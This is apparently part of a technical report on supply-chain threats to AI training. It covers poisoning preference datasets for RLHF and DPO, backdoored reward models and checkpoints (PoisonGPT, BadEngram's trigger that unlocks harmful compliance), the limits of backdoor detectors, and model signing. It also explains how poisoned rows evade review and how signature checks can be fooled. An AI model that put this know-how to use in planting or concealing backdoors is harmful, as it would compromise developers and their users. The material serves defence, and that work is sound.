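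The training also made only a single pass over the data. It used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Pathmanathan and colleagues used LoRA too, and their attacks grew stronger over several passes, so the single pass is a more plausible cause than LoRA. The trigger is another possible cause, because the model has to recognise a subject that people can phrase in many ways, which is probably harder to learn than a fixed string. PoisonBench found results from near zero to 82 points with a smaller share of altered rows, so 7% and 30% are not surprising.

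### How many rows an attack needs in theory

Experiments can show that a particular attack worked, but not that a smaller one would fail. Two groups have tried to derive mathematically how many rows an attack needs, for simplified models that compute preferences from fixed numerical features of each answer.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, considered an attacker who adds pairs to a clean dataset to steer training towards a chosen target model. For RLHF with single responses, they proved that the smallest successful attack needs no more than about

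$$\frac{1}{0.278}\left(\lambda\|\omega\|^2 + 2n\|\omega\|\right)$$

pairs. Here *n* is the number of clean pairs, ω is the list of reward model parameters that would produce the target, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large parameters. The bound grows in proportion to *n*, because the added rows have to outweigh the clean ones. It is also very loose. With 42,537 clean pairs and a parameter vector of length 1, it allows for about 306,000 added pairs, seven times the original dataset, whereas Rando and Tramèr succeeded with about 5%.

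For DPO, Nika and colleagues also proved a lower bound, a number of added pairs below which no attack can reach the target. If *d* is the distance between the parameters of the target and those of the reference model, and the attacker must hit the target almost exactly, the bound is

$$2\left\lceil \frac{\lambda d^2}{2 \times 0.278} \right\rceil - n$$

With λ = 1 and *d* = 3, the first term is 34. Subtracting 42,537 clean pairs gives a negative number, so the theorem doesn't rule out an attack of any size. It becomes informative when the clean dataset is very small or the target is very far away. If the attacker writes the entire dataset, the minimum is 34 pairs, and Nika and colleagues show how to build an attack of about that size.

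Changing existing labels is a different problem, since the attacker can't invent convenient new pairs. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analysed it for DPO. Training follows the gradient, which gives the direction and size of each update. Write Δψ for the difference between the features of a pair's two answers, and *z* for β times the gap in the DPO loss, which measures how strongly the model prefers the first answer. If the first answer is the chosen one, the pair contributes −βσ(−*z*)Δψ to the gradient. With the label flipped, it contributes βσ(*z*)Δψ. The difference is

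$$\beta\left[\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)\right]\Delta\psi = \beta\,\Delta\psi$$

because the two σ terms always add up to 1. A flipped label therefore pushes training by a fixed amount in a fixed direction, whatever the model has learned so far. To reach a target, the attacker has to find a set of flips whose pushes add up to the right total. If *g* is the gradient of the clean data at the target, an exact attack needs at least ‖*g*‖/(2β) flips.

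Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can reach the target. In principle, a publisher could use these conditions to certify that a dataset resists small attacks. The certificate would apply only to a specified target and to these simplified models. In a full neural network, the effect of a flipped label on training changes as the model learns.

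Yang and colleagues note that, in theory, a smaller β weakens each flip, so an attacker may need more of them. In an experiment, however, Pathmanathan and colleagues found that models became more vulnerable as β fell. The two results are compatible because the theoretical statement holds *g* fixed, while in practice β also affects *g*. Lowering β is therefore not a reliable defense.

Yang and colleagues tested their methods on small subsets of the Reddit data, with 7 flips among 50 pairs and 10 among 401. They chose the flips first and derived the target from them, so they knew a solution existed. The tests show that an attacker can efficiently find a suitable set of flips when one exists, but not that one exists for every behaviour an attacker might want.

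Yang and colleagues describe the earlier paper by Nika and colleagues as showing that an attacker needs to add pairs in proportion to the size of the dataset. But the proportional terms in its theorems are upper bounds, so they show only that this many pairs is enough. A large dataset may well be harder to poison, but these theorems don't prove it.

### Several training stages and verifiable rewards

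A team that downloads data for several stages of training gives an attacker several opportunities. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies attacks that span supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Best-of-Venom suggests that poisoning at different stages can be mutually reinforcing. The planted answers in the fine-tuning data made the language model more likely to produce the desired mentions, and the poisoned reward model then selected them. When Baumgärtner and colleagues substituted a clean reward model, it selected few of those answers until they made up the majority. The researchers therefore recommend getting the fine-tuning and preference datasets from different sources. Datasets from different publishers still share a source if they come through the same mirror.

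Later training on clean data may not undo earlier poisoning. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that was first trained on poisoned reasoning examples, then went through DPO on 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions. DPO made the attack less successful, but the attack still worked more than half the time. The model also got worse at its legitimate tasks.

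Some teams avoid preference data and train on verifiable rewards. A fixed rule replaces the reward model and checks, for example, whether the answer to a sum is right or whether a program passes its tests. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* calls GRPO with such rewards "essentially robust" to preference poisoning because the training uses no outside preference labels. This is true of labels almost by definition, but it doesn't cover GRPO with a downloaded reward model, which indirectly brings in someone else's preference data.

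Attackers can still alter the data used to train with verifiable rewards. The same work cites Blagoev and colleagues, who poisoned GRPO in a decentralised system where untrusted machines generated the answers, but it sets that case aside because it assumes central training with a trusted computing provider. Even with trusted machines, the rule has to check the model's output against a correct answer or tests, which datasets for this kind of training usually store next to the prompt. If a mirror changes a stored answer from 12 to 21, the rule will reward the model for writing 21. A team that uses verifiable rewards therefore needs to check its downloads as carefully as one that trains on preferences.

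### What someone who controls the whole file can do

A dishonest annotator can alter only the rows they handle, so researchers studying annotators have to consider whether altering 0.5% or 5% of the rows is realistic. Rando and Tramèr suggest that 5% might be impractical. A mirror operator doesn't face this limit, because changing 2,000 rows takes no more access than changing 20. For a mirror operator, the percentages in these experiments only show how small a change is enough.

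Two caveats that researchers attach to these attacks do not apply to a mirror operator. The operator has the entire preference dataset. Wang and colleagues list such access as a limiting assumption of their attack and call for studies in which the attacker sees only a small part. The operator can also alter 25% of the data, the share that Pathmanathan and colleagues needed without a trigger and describe as impractical to alter in the real world. To find influential rows, the operator can train a model on the clean public copy, though they may have to guess which model the victim will use.

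The risk of discovery is the main limit on how the operator can alter the data. If the operator reversed every label, the trained model would prefer bad answers everywhere, and the first ordinary test would reveal the problem. A backdoor is much harder to detect with such tests, since Rando and Tramèr's reward models kept their normal accuracy even with 10% of the rows altered.

A mirror operator can also remove rows, which a dishonest annotator usually can't. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes poisoning by deletion as understudied and notes that developers unintentionally do something very similar when they filter out harmful or unhelpful rows. There is little experimental evidence on how many rows an attacker would have to remove, so the thresholds for flipped labels can't be used to estimate this risk.

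### Whether a reader would notice

Suppose someone at the company in Shanghai reads 100 random rows before training. If 5% of the prompts contain the same odd string, the chance of seeing it at least once is over 99%. At 0.5%, the chance drops to 39%. The reader may also fail to recognise a trigger that looks like ordinary text. In PoisonBench, triggers that didn't fit the surrounding prompt tended to work better, so an attacker may have to accept a less effective trigger to stay hidden.

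Without a trigger, a flipped label is hard to tell from an honest disagreement. Rando and Tramèr's clean reward model agreed with the human labels on only 73% of test pairs, and annotators often disagree with each other. Harmful prompts and answers aren't suspicious either, because a harmlessness dataset needs them. In Best-of-Venom, Baumgärtner and colleagues had a language model write the planted answers as variations on the originals, and found the two very similar in wording and meaning.

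Automatic filters did little better in these studies. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried several methods of finding unusual rows from the model's internal representations, gradients or training loss. Most failed to separate poisoned rows from clean ones. Removing the rows with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poisoned rows that the attacker had chosen using the clean model, but missed most of those chosen at random.

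Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of rows with the highest loss, which weakened the attack but made the model less safe. The share of prompts with longer answers fell from 73% to 65%, while the share of harmful answers rose from 10% to 12%. Training methods that tolerate noisy labels aren't a reliable remedy either. Fu and colleagues tested one with Llama 2 7B, and the attack was almost as strong as with ordinary DPO.

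Datasets with images are even harder to inspect. *DPOison-VL* (2026) describes an attack on DPO for models that process both images and text. The attack changes the images in ways people can't see and leaves every preference label valid, so a reviewer could check every prompt and label without finding anything wrong. Comparing the dataset's digest with that of the publisher's copy would still detect the change.

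Accidental errors, which nobody is trying to hide, give some idea of how long a visible problem can last. In late 2023, staff at Argilla, a maker of data-labelling software, sorted UltraFeedback by score and found hundreds of answers with a very high overall score, often 10 out of 10, and a highly negative written critique in the same row. The dataset's maintainers corrected the scores at the end of December, about three months after its release. By then, Hugging Face had already trained Zephyr, a popular chat model, on pairs derived from the faulty scores.

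Skywork, a Chinese AI developer, released a preference dataset of about 80,000 pairs in September 2024. Roughly 5,000 pairs had prompts that overlapped with RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, so models trained on the dataset could get inflated scores on that test. Skywork published a second version without those pairs the following month. A training script that pins the first version will keep downloading the overlapping pairs.

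## Altered reward models and checkpoints, and the limits of inspecting them

An attacker who alters a checkpoint can do the training or editing themselves, test the result and try again until it works. The victim then only has to load the file. Poisoning a preference dataset works only if the victim's training run turns the altered rows into bad behaviour, and often it doesn't. Filtering training data doesn't protect against an altered checkpoint, because the victim never receives the data behind the change.

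An altered reward model affects every language model that a team trains with it. Suppose the company in Shanghai generates 32 answers to each prompt, keeps the one its reward model scores highest, and trains on those. Its language model recommends a certain product in 1% of answers, and someone has altered the reward model to rank any such answer first. The chance that at least one of the 32 answers contains the recommendation is

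$$1 - 0.99^{32} \approx 27.5\%$$

If the language model learned to imitate the selected answers perfectly, it would recommend the product in 27.5% of answers after one round and in more than 99.9% after two. Real training is less exact, but Best-of-Venom used this kind of selection, and most of its favourable mentions became almost as common. Deleting the reward model would not remove the preference, which would already be in the language model's own weights.

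### PoisonGPT and BadEngram

The two demonstrations described here altered language models rather than reward models. In 2023, the company Mithril Security changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI. When asked who first set foot on the Moon, the altered model named Yuri Gagarin. Huynh and Hardouin report in *PoisonGPT* that its accuracy on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. They uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, without the "h".

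The ToxiGen result is weak evidence that tests can't catch such an edit, because ToxiGen contains no questions about the Moon. A single question about the Moon landing would have revealed the edit, but a tester can't know in advance which question to ask. The article also promoted a tool for proving where models come from, which Mithril was about to launch. In a press report in the AI Incident Database, Huynh called the model mostly educational and said it had little impact.

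Comparing the file's digest with that of EleutherAI's original would have exposed the change. But a user who mistyped the name would have checked the file against the impostor's digest and found a match.

In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered a much larger and newer model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, released in August 2026. The model has 176 billion parameters, of which about 51 billion form a lookup table. Short sequences of tokens in the input retrieve values from this table, and a small group of other tensors controls how those values enter the model's computation. Fogel and colleagues changed six of these tensors, which hold 32.8 million parameters (0.019% of the model), to make the model comply with harmful requests whenever the prompt contained a nonsense string. The results table shows how often it did so on two standard sets of harmful requests.

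| Model | Trigger in the prompt | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original | Yes | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered | No | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered | Yes | 47.8% | 64.0% |

Fogel and colleagues made a separate altered copy for each set and wrapped every request in a fixed jailbreak template, wording designed to get around a model's refusals. Without the trigger, the altered copies were no more likely to comply than the original. On 100 ordinary factual questions, the AdvBench copy answered 84 correctly and the original 87, a difference that could easily be chance.

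They also wrote a program that checks a checkpoint against a signed manifest before loading it. It accepted the original, rejected the altered copy and flagged exactly the six changed tensors. The check has to cover the whole model, because a check that skipped these six tensors could have compared 99.98% of the parameters without finding any difference. The program can't detect a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed it, or a change to the model in memory after the check.

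### Malicious code and malicious weights

PoisonGPT and BadEngram both changed the numbers in a model. A model file can also carry ordinary malware, which runs on the user's computer when the file loads. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats these as separate problems. Malware scanners are the first defence against malicious code, but they can't detect a backdoor in the weights.

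The file format and the loading options determine whether a model file can run code. Digregorio and colleagues compared the main ones:

| Format and setting | Can loading or using it run arbitrary code by design? | What it restores |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | Yes | The whole model, in many cases |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | No, the loader accepts only tensors and simple data types | Weights |
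| TensorFlow SavedModel | Yes | The whole model |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | No, it blocks untrusted code inside layers | The whole model |
| ONNX | No, it allows only a fixed set of operations | The whole model |

A "no" in this table describes what the developers intended. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in methods advertised as secure for loading whole models. Each flaw let a malicious file run any code it contained, and some affected Keras's safe mode.

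Safetensors avoids most of this risk by storing much less. A safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists the name, number type, shape and position of each tensor, and the rest of the file is raw numbers. The final layer of a reward model might have this entry:

`"score.weight": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [1, 4096], "data_offsets": [0, 16384]}`

The safetensors format stores weights as numbers and has no place for executable code. The loader reads 16,384 bytes as 4,096 numbers, for example, but any other 4,096 numbers of the same type would make an equally valid file. The format therefore doesn't show whether the weights are the publisher's or how the model will behave.

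The format also doesn't protect the other files in a repository. Some models come with Python files that the loading library runs if the user allows it. Changing a settings file or the chat template, which formats conversations for the model, can alter the model's behaviour without changing its weights.

### Whether tests can replace a verified origin

A team can rely on testing and inspecting its copy of the weights, without knowing where they came from, only if the tests bring out any bad behaviour or the available tools can detect a difference between harmful and harmless weights. The team also has to train with the same file that it examined.

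Random tests are unlikely to set off a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a scanner developed at Microsoft, many of which used a five-token trigger. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10²² five-token strings, and trying them all at a million per second would take about a billion years.

Searching for a trigger is easier in practice, because a backdoor often responds to an approximate version of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that, in a model with 270 million parameters, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. But a trigger can also be a topic or a writing style, in which case there is no list of strings to try.

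A team that inspects a checkpoint needs to train with the same file. If its training cluster downloads the model again through a mirror after the inspection, the team can confirm that its findings apply to the second copy only by comparing the digests of the two files.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Harmful weights don't always look different from harmless ones. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved this for certain models. They imagine a bank that pays an untrusted company to train a classifier for loan applications. An honest company would return a classifier *h*, which labels each application +1 (approve) or −1 (refuse). The dishonest company returns a different classifier *h̃* and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can take any application *x* and compute a slightly different one, *x′*, such that

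$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$$

It could then tell a rejected applicant how to change the last digits of the requested amount to get the loan.

The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test *D* gives almost the same results for honest and backdoored classifiers:

$$\left|\Pr[D(h)=1]-\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]\right| \le \varepsilon$$

Here ε is negligible in the cryptographic sense, and "efficient" means that the test runs in time polynomial in the classifier's size. In the black-box version of the definition, the test can only submit inputs and read outputs. In the white-box version, it can also read the classifier's full description, including every weight.

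The black-box theorem covers any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. The backdoored classifier behaves differently from the original only when the input contains a valid signature, which nobody can forge without the key. Even someone who can query both classifiers therefore has no feasible way to find an input on which they differ. The theorem does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who reads the weights, because they might notice the part that checks signatures.

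The white-box theorems cover far fewer models. One applies to random Fourier features, a training method that keeps the first layer's random numbers fixed, and assumes that certain lattice problems are hard. The other applies to random networks with a single hidden layer, and assumes that finding a dense cluster hidden in a random graph is hard. In both cases, the attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

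Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, detecting backdoors in any kind of classifier is impossible for someone who can only query it. For someone who has the weights, they proved this only for two kinds of model, and today's language models and reward models are neither.

Later theorems cover more models, but still not ordinary checkpoints. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the white-box result to language models whose trainers used indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program to hide how it works. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa object that this obfuscation is far from practical and that the honest models would have to contain obfuscated parts too.

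Bogdanov and colleagues prove that even a test with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish their backdoored deep networks from networks without a backdoor. The result holds only if the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers don't stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. They also point out a weakness in the 2022 backdoor based on lattice problems. Anyone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than those the key provides.

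Backdoors that come only from poisoned labels can't be hidden this well. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a training run that plants such a backdoor has learned from the poisoned examples how to recognise the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples can learn the same rule by repeating the training. The proof also covers poisoned preference pairs that affect a language model through a reward model.

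Kaneko's result doesn't cover weights that an attacker writes directly, so someone who alters a checkpoint has, in theory, more ways to hide a backdoor than someone who poisons labels. The result also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which a team that has just downloaded a checkpoint doesn't have.

### What current detectors find

Most real attackers probably don't use cryptographic constructions, so a detector can be useful even though it can't find every possible backdoor. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI to develop detectors. "Trojan" is its word for a backdoor. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe two main approaches:

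- **Weight analysis** looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the analyst has reference models for comparison. In large models, the signs of a backdoor become too faint.
- **Trigger inversion** works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It needs much more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as the models grew.

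Neither approach solves the problem for large language models. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods obsolete for these models, partly because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. Methods that worked on images often failed on text.

A detector can also flag a real weakness in a model that nobody has tampered with. Models sometimes learn faulty shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker may be able to exploit these shortcuts like a planted backdoor. Reese and colleagues call them "natural trojans".

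Microsoft's scanner targets a narrower class of backdoor. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner gives the model the marker that normally precedes a user's message, collects 510 outputs and looks for recurring text fragments. It then picks out the fragments that the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt and that make its answers unusually predictable and unlike its normal ones. Finally, it adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and measures how much the answers change.

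Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on two kinds of backdoor, in models with up to 14 billion parameters:

| Effect of the trigger | Backdoored models detected |
|---|---|
| The model gives a fixed hostile reply | 36 of 41 (88%) |
| The model writes insecure code | 5 of 6 (83%) |

In the fixed-reply test, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a small sample. A scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. Even a 1% rate would produce about 21,000 false alarms across the 2.1 million models on Hugging Face.

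Microsoft says its scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it as one of several defences. Backdoors that respond to a topic are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a backdoor triggered by obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it. The test used the idea behind Microsoft's scanner but not the full program, which prompts the model in a more targeted way.

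In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test whether backdoors can be detected without a trusted copy of the model or the training data. In one test, they ranked about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger by how often each produced the harmful behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. Since they had put the trigger on the list themselves, this shows only that a defender may recognise a trigger once they happen to try it. Three methods that searched for the trigger using the model's gradients never found it.

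The ranking could also be meaningless. In one Qwen model that classified prompts as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens made the model label harmful prompts as safe. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by their meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They recovered the triggers in toy models but not in more realistic settings.

A team that finds a backdoor still doesn't have a usable model. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the models' attention heads, the components that relate different parts of the input. The average success rate of backdoors against refusal fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models lost about a quarter of their score on a general-knowledge test. Downloading a clean copy is simpler if one is available.

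### Inspection with and without a trusted digest

A team with a trusted digest can check whether someone altered a checkpoint after publication by hashing it, without using a scanner. Hashing 131 gigabytes takes minutes on an ordinary server and detects a change to any weight, including one that adds a backdoor no efficient test could find. The undetectability theorems don't cover a mirror operator's tampering in this case, because they concern a trainer who delivers the only copy.

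Inspection is still useful after the digest matches, because it may reveal a backdoor or an accidental fault in the publisher's own file. The findings apply to every copy with the same digest, so one well-equipped laboratory can examine a checkpoint for many teams.

Without a trusted digest, a clean scan is evidence only against the kinds of backdoor the scanner can find. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that a checkpoint contains a fixed-reply backdoor. If the scanner detects 88% of these and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1.3%. If the team instead thinks there is a 10% chance of an edited fact like the one in PoisonGPT, a clean result probably leaves that chance near 10%, because the model has no trigger phrase or memorised poisoned examples for the scanner to find.

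Such a team will usually learn more by getting a digest, or a second copy, through an unrelated route. If the two copies match, an attacker could have tampered with the file only by making the same change on both routes or by altering it before it reached either.

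## The right publisher: how models and datasets are signed

Fetching every digest by a separate route is extra work for each release. A digital signature removes most of that work, because the digests can then travel with the files through an untrusted mirror. The publisher creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key *sk* secret and hands out the public key *pk*. To sign a message *m*, such as a manifest, the publisher computes

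$$s = \text{Sign}(sk, m)$$

and anyone with the public key can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which accepts or rejects the signature. In a secure scheme, nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing thousands of genuine ones.

Suppose a mirror operator replaces the university group's reward model. The new file's digest won't match the one in the manifest, and if the operator rewrites the manifest too, its signature will no longer be valid. The company in Shanghai still has to get the group's public key through a channel the operator doesn't control, but only once, because the same key works for later releases.

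A digest from a trusted source establishes integrity, meaning the bytes have not changed. A valid signature also establishes authenticity, meaning the holder of a particular private key approved those bytes. The holder may still have approved a backdoored model, knowingly or not.

### Signing and checking one checkpoint

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a signing tool for models in April 2025. In June, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented its signature format as a standard. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the tool on Granite 3.2 2B Instruct, a small language model from IBM:

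1. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder, including the settings and the tokenizer. The tester first deletes the folder's Git history to keep it out of the signature.
2. It writes a manifest that lists each file's path and digest, in a standard format for statements about software (in-toto).
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It puts the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check them into one file, `model.sig`. The model's own files stay as they were.
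5. After a download, the user's copy of the tool hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature and the signer.

Red Hat then deleted `config.json`, the settings file, and ran the check again. The check failed with a signature mismatch, so the tool detects missing files as well as altered ones.

As Red Hat notes, signing each file separately instead of signing the whole list lets people combine files that the publisher never meant to go together. A mirror operator could pair this month's weights with last month's tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid.

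Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, recommend checking a model's signature each time someone uploads the model, deploys it or uses it to build another. In an alignment pipeline, that includes each time someone loads a reward model for training.

### Bare keys, certificates and login identities

The format accepts three main kinds of key, which differ mostly in how a verifier connects the key with a publisher.

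| Kind of key | What the publisher must protect | What the verifier must already know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key pair | A long-lived private key | The public key | Nothing in the key identifies its owner |
| Certificate chain | A private key, plus a certificate that links it to a name | A trusted root certificate and the expected name | A careless or compromised authority can certify an impostor |
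| Sigstore | A login account | The expected account, its login provider and Sigstore's root keys | Anyone who controls the account can sign |

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party. In a chain, a root authority certifies an intermediate one, which certifies the publisher, so a verifier that trusts the root can check publishers it has never dealt with. The tool also accepts self-signed certificates, which add little more than a label to a bare key because the publisher certifies its own name.

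Sigstore, an open-source signing project, lets publishers sign without having to store and protect a private key. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. The publisher logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft and receives a token that proves the login. The signing program creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority returns a certificate, typically valid for only ten minutes, that ties the key to the account. The program signs the manifest with the private key, which is then no longer needed, and records the signature in a public transparency log.

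Users can still verify the model years later, because the log entry shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid. A company can also use the log to spot signatures it never authorised, such as those made by a rogue employee. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0, recommends this method as the default for all model pipelines.

Sources disagree about whether Sigstore verification works without an internet connection. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that it happens entirely offline. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, recommends bare keys or certificates for isolated clusters because Sigstore's method needs its public services. The accounts probably differ because the signature file contains the certificate and the proof of the log entry, but the verifier also needs a current copy of Sigstore's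 root keys.

### Which signer to expect

The tool's command for checking a Sigstore signature requires the user to specify the account that should have signed the model and the provider that confirmed the login. Without these details, the tool could only establish that somebody had signed the model.

In Red Hat's demonstration, the tester downloads IBM's model, signs it with a personal account and tells the tool to expect that account. The check succeeds, although IBM had nothing to do with the signature. A mirror operator could sign an altered reward model in the same way. Forging the university group's signature is infeasible, but signing with one's own account takes a minute, so the failure to plan for is a valid signature from the wrong party.

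The company in Shanghai therefore shouldn't copy the expected account from the mirror's page or from the signature file. The group's own website or a published paper would be a better source.

Verifiers who need a certificate must also decide where to get it. NVIDIA signs models in its NGC catalogue, and NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the certificate from the catalogue's server. As with digests, someone who controlled that server could replace the certificate together with the model and its signature, though users who had saved the original certificate would notice.

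NVIDIA illustrates its "Signed" badge with a 131-gigabyte copy of Llama 3.1, a model that Meta developed. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA released this copy. To know whether it matches Meta's release, a user has to trust NVIDIA or compare the copy with a digest from Meta. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, describe the same trade-off for software. Signing by the registry is easier for package maintainers, but users then can't detect malicious changes made while the registry was handling the packages.

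Kliukovkin points out that if a verifier checks only the signer, any model the expected party has ever signed will pass. Suppose the university group also publishes a deliberately faulty reward model for research. A mirror operator could serve it under the good model's name, with a genuine signature. The verifier's policy should therefore name the expected model, and where possible its version, as well as the signer.

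An attacker who controls the storage can also delete the signature. Under Kliukovkin's proposal for the model-serving platform KServe, a model does not start if the signature is missing or the checking program crashes. The proposal also includes a mode that only warns, which he regards as a temporary migration aid, not a security control. Strict checking lets the attacker stop models from starting, which Kliukovkin considers an acceptable drawback.

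### When someone else registers the name

A hub account's name doesn't reliably show who published a model, because someone else can take over the name. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and recreate its models at the same addresses.

Suppose the university group closes its account. The company's training script, which loads the reward model by name, stops working. If a stranger then registers the group's old account name and uploads a different model under the same title, the script works again and loads the stranger's file.

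A takeover is harder to notice if the group first moves its models to another account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so scripts keep working. If the group then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the stranger's model takes precedence over the redirect. The scripts never fail, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI, which offered Hugging Face models with a green check mark if Google had verified that they could run on the service. Some of the models' authors had since deleted their accounts. The team registered one of the deleted account names, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to its own server, and gained access to the container where Vertex AI ran it. A similar test worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Thousands of open-source repositories also referred to models whose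 names anyone could claim. After the team reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models without an owner and blocking their deployment.

A signature would stop the substitution if the script expected the original signer. With a bare key, the stranger can't sign, because the private key was never part of the hub account. With Sigstore, the protection depends on how the login identifies the signer. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that hubs could act as login providers, so that publishers sign automatically when they upload. If the certificate then contained only the hub account's name, the stranger would receive a valid certificate for the old name and pass the check. The hub could prevent this by certifying an account number that it never reuses. An email address has a similar weakness if its domain lapses and someone else registers it.

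Strict checking also rejects releases from honest successors. If another laboratory takes over the reward model and signs the next release itself, the company's script will reject it until someone approves the new signer. Before closing the account, the university group could make that decision easier by signing a notice that names its successor.

Unit 42 recommends pinning models to an exact commit (a saved revision) and keeping copies of important ones in trusted storage. Pinning helps because a stranger can't feasibly recreate a repository with the same commit identifier. Files that come through a mirror still need a digest check, even when the commit is pinned.

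### Files outside the manifest

A signature protects only the files that the manifest lists. If the university group signs a manifest that lists only its reward model's four weight shards, a mirror operator can change the settings file or the chat template without invalidating the signature.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) examined this gap in fifteen language and vision-language models and showed that changes to the text and settings around a model can alter what users see while the weights stay the same. Signing the whole bundle prevents such changes from going unnoticed. Arif and colleagues also assume that developers routinely verify weights, which is optimistic, since Nguyen and colleagues found no such checks in the code patterns they examined.

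Hugging Face's older signing system, which lets publishers sign individual commits, can leave similar gaps. Schorlemmer and colleagues note that signed and unsigned commits can alternate in one repository. A model's weights may therefore come from a signed commit and its settings from a later unsigned one.

Preference datasets have settings too, such as a file that lists which data files the loading program should use as the training split. The publisher should sign this settings file along with the rows.

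### What signing and checking cost

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that attackers are already exploiting weaknesses in the supply chain for open models and that hubs urgently need to adopt signing. They also present the opposing view that open models have more pressing problems, that the tools are changing too quickly to settle on a solution, and that any workable solution would cost too much. In response to the second objection, they propose building signing into hubs rather than into the fast-changing training frameworks.

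They answer the cost objection with measurements from a server with 128 virtual processors and 240 gigabytes of memory:

| Model | Size of all files | Time to hash | Time to hash and sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.9 GB | 1.05 s | 1.48 s |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 262.9 GB | 167 s | 168 s |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,276 GB | 1,941 s | 1,941 s |

Signing adds about half a second, mostly for contacting the transparency log. Checking the signature takes about 6 milliseconds on top of the hashing. The 70B repository is nine times as large as the 8B one but took 159 times as long to hash, because it doesn't fit in memory and the server had to read more of it from disk.

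These times depend on a method that splits large files into chunks, by default of one gigabyte, and hashes them in parallel. The final digest is

$$H\big(H(C_1) \,\|\, H(C_2) \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, H(C_n)\big)$$

for chunks *C₁* to *Cₙ*. It differs from the plain SHA-256 digest of the same file, so a user can't compare it directly with the value on a hub's page.

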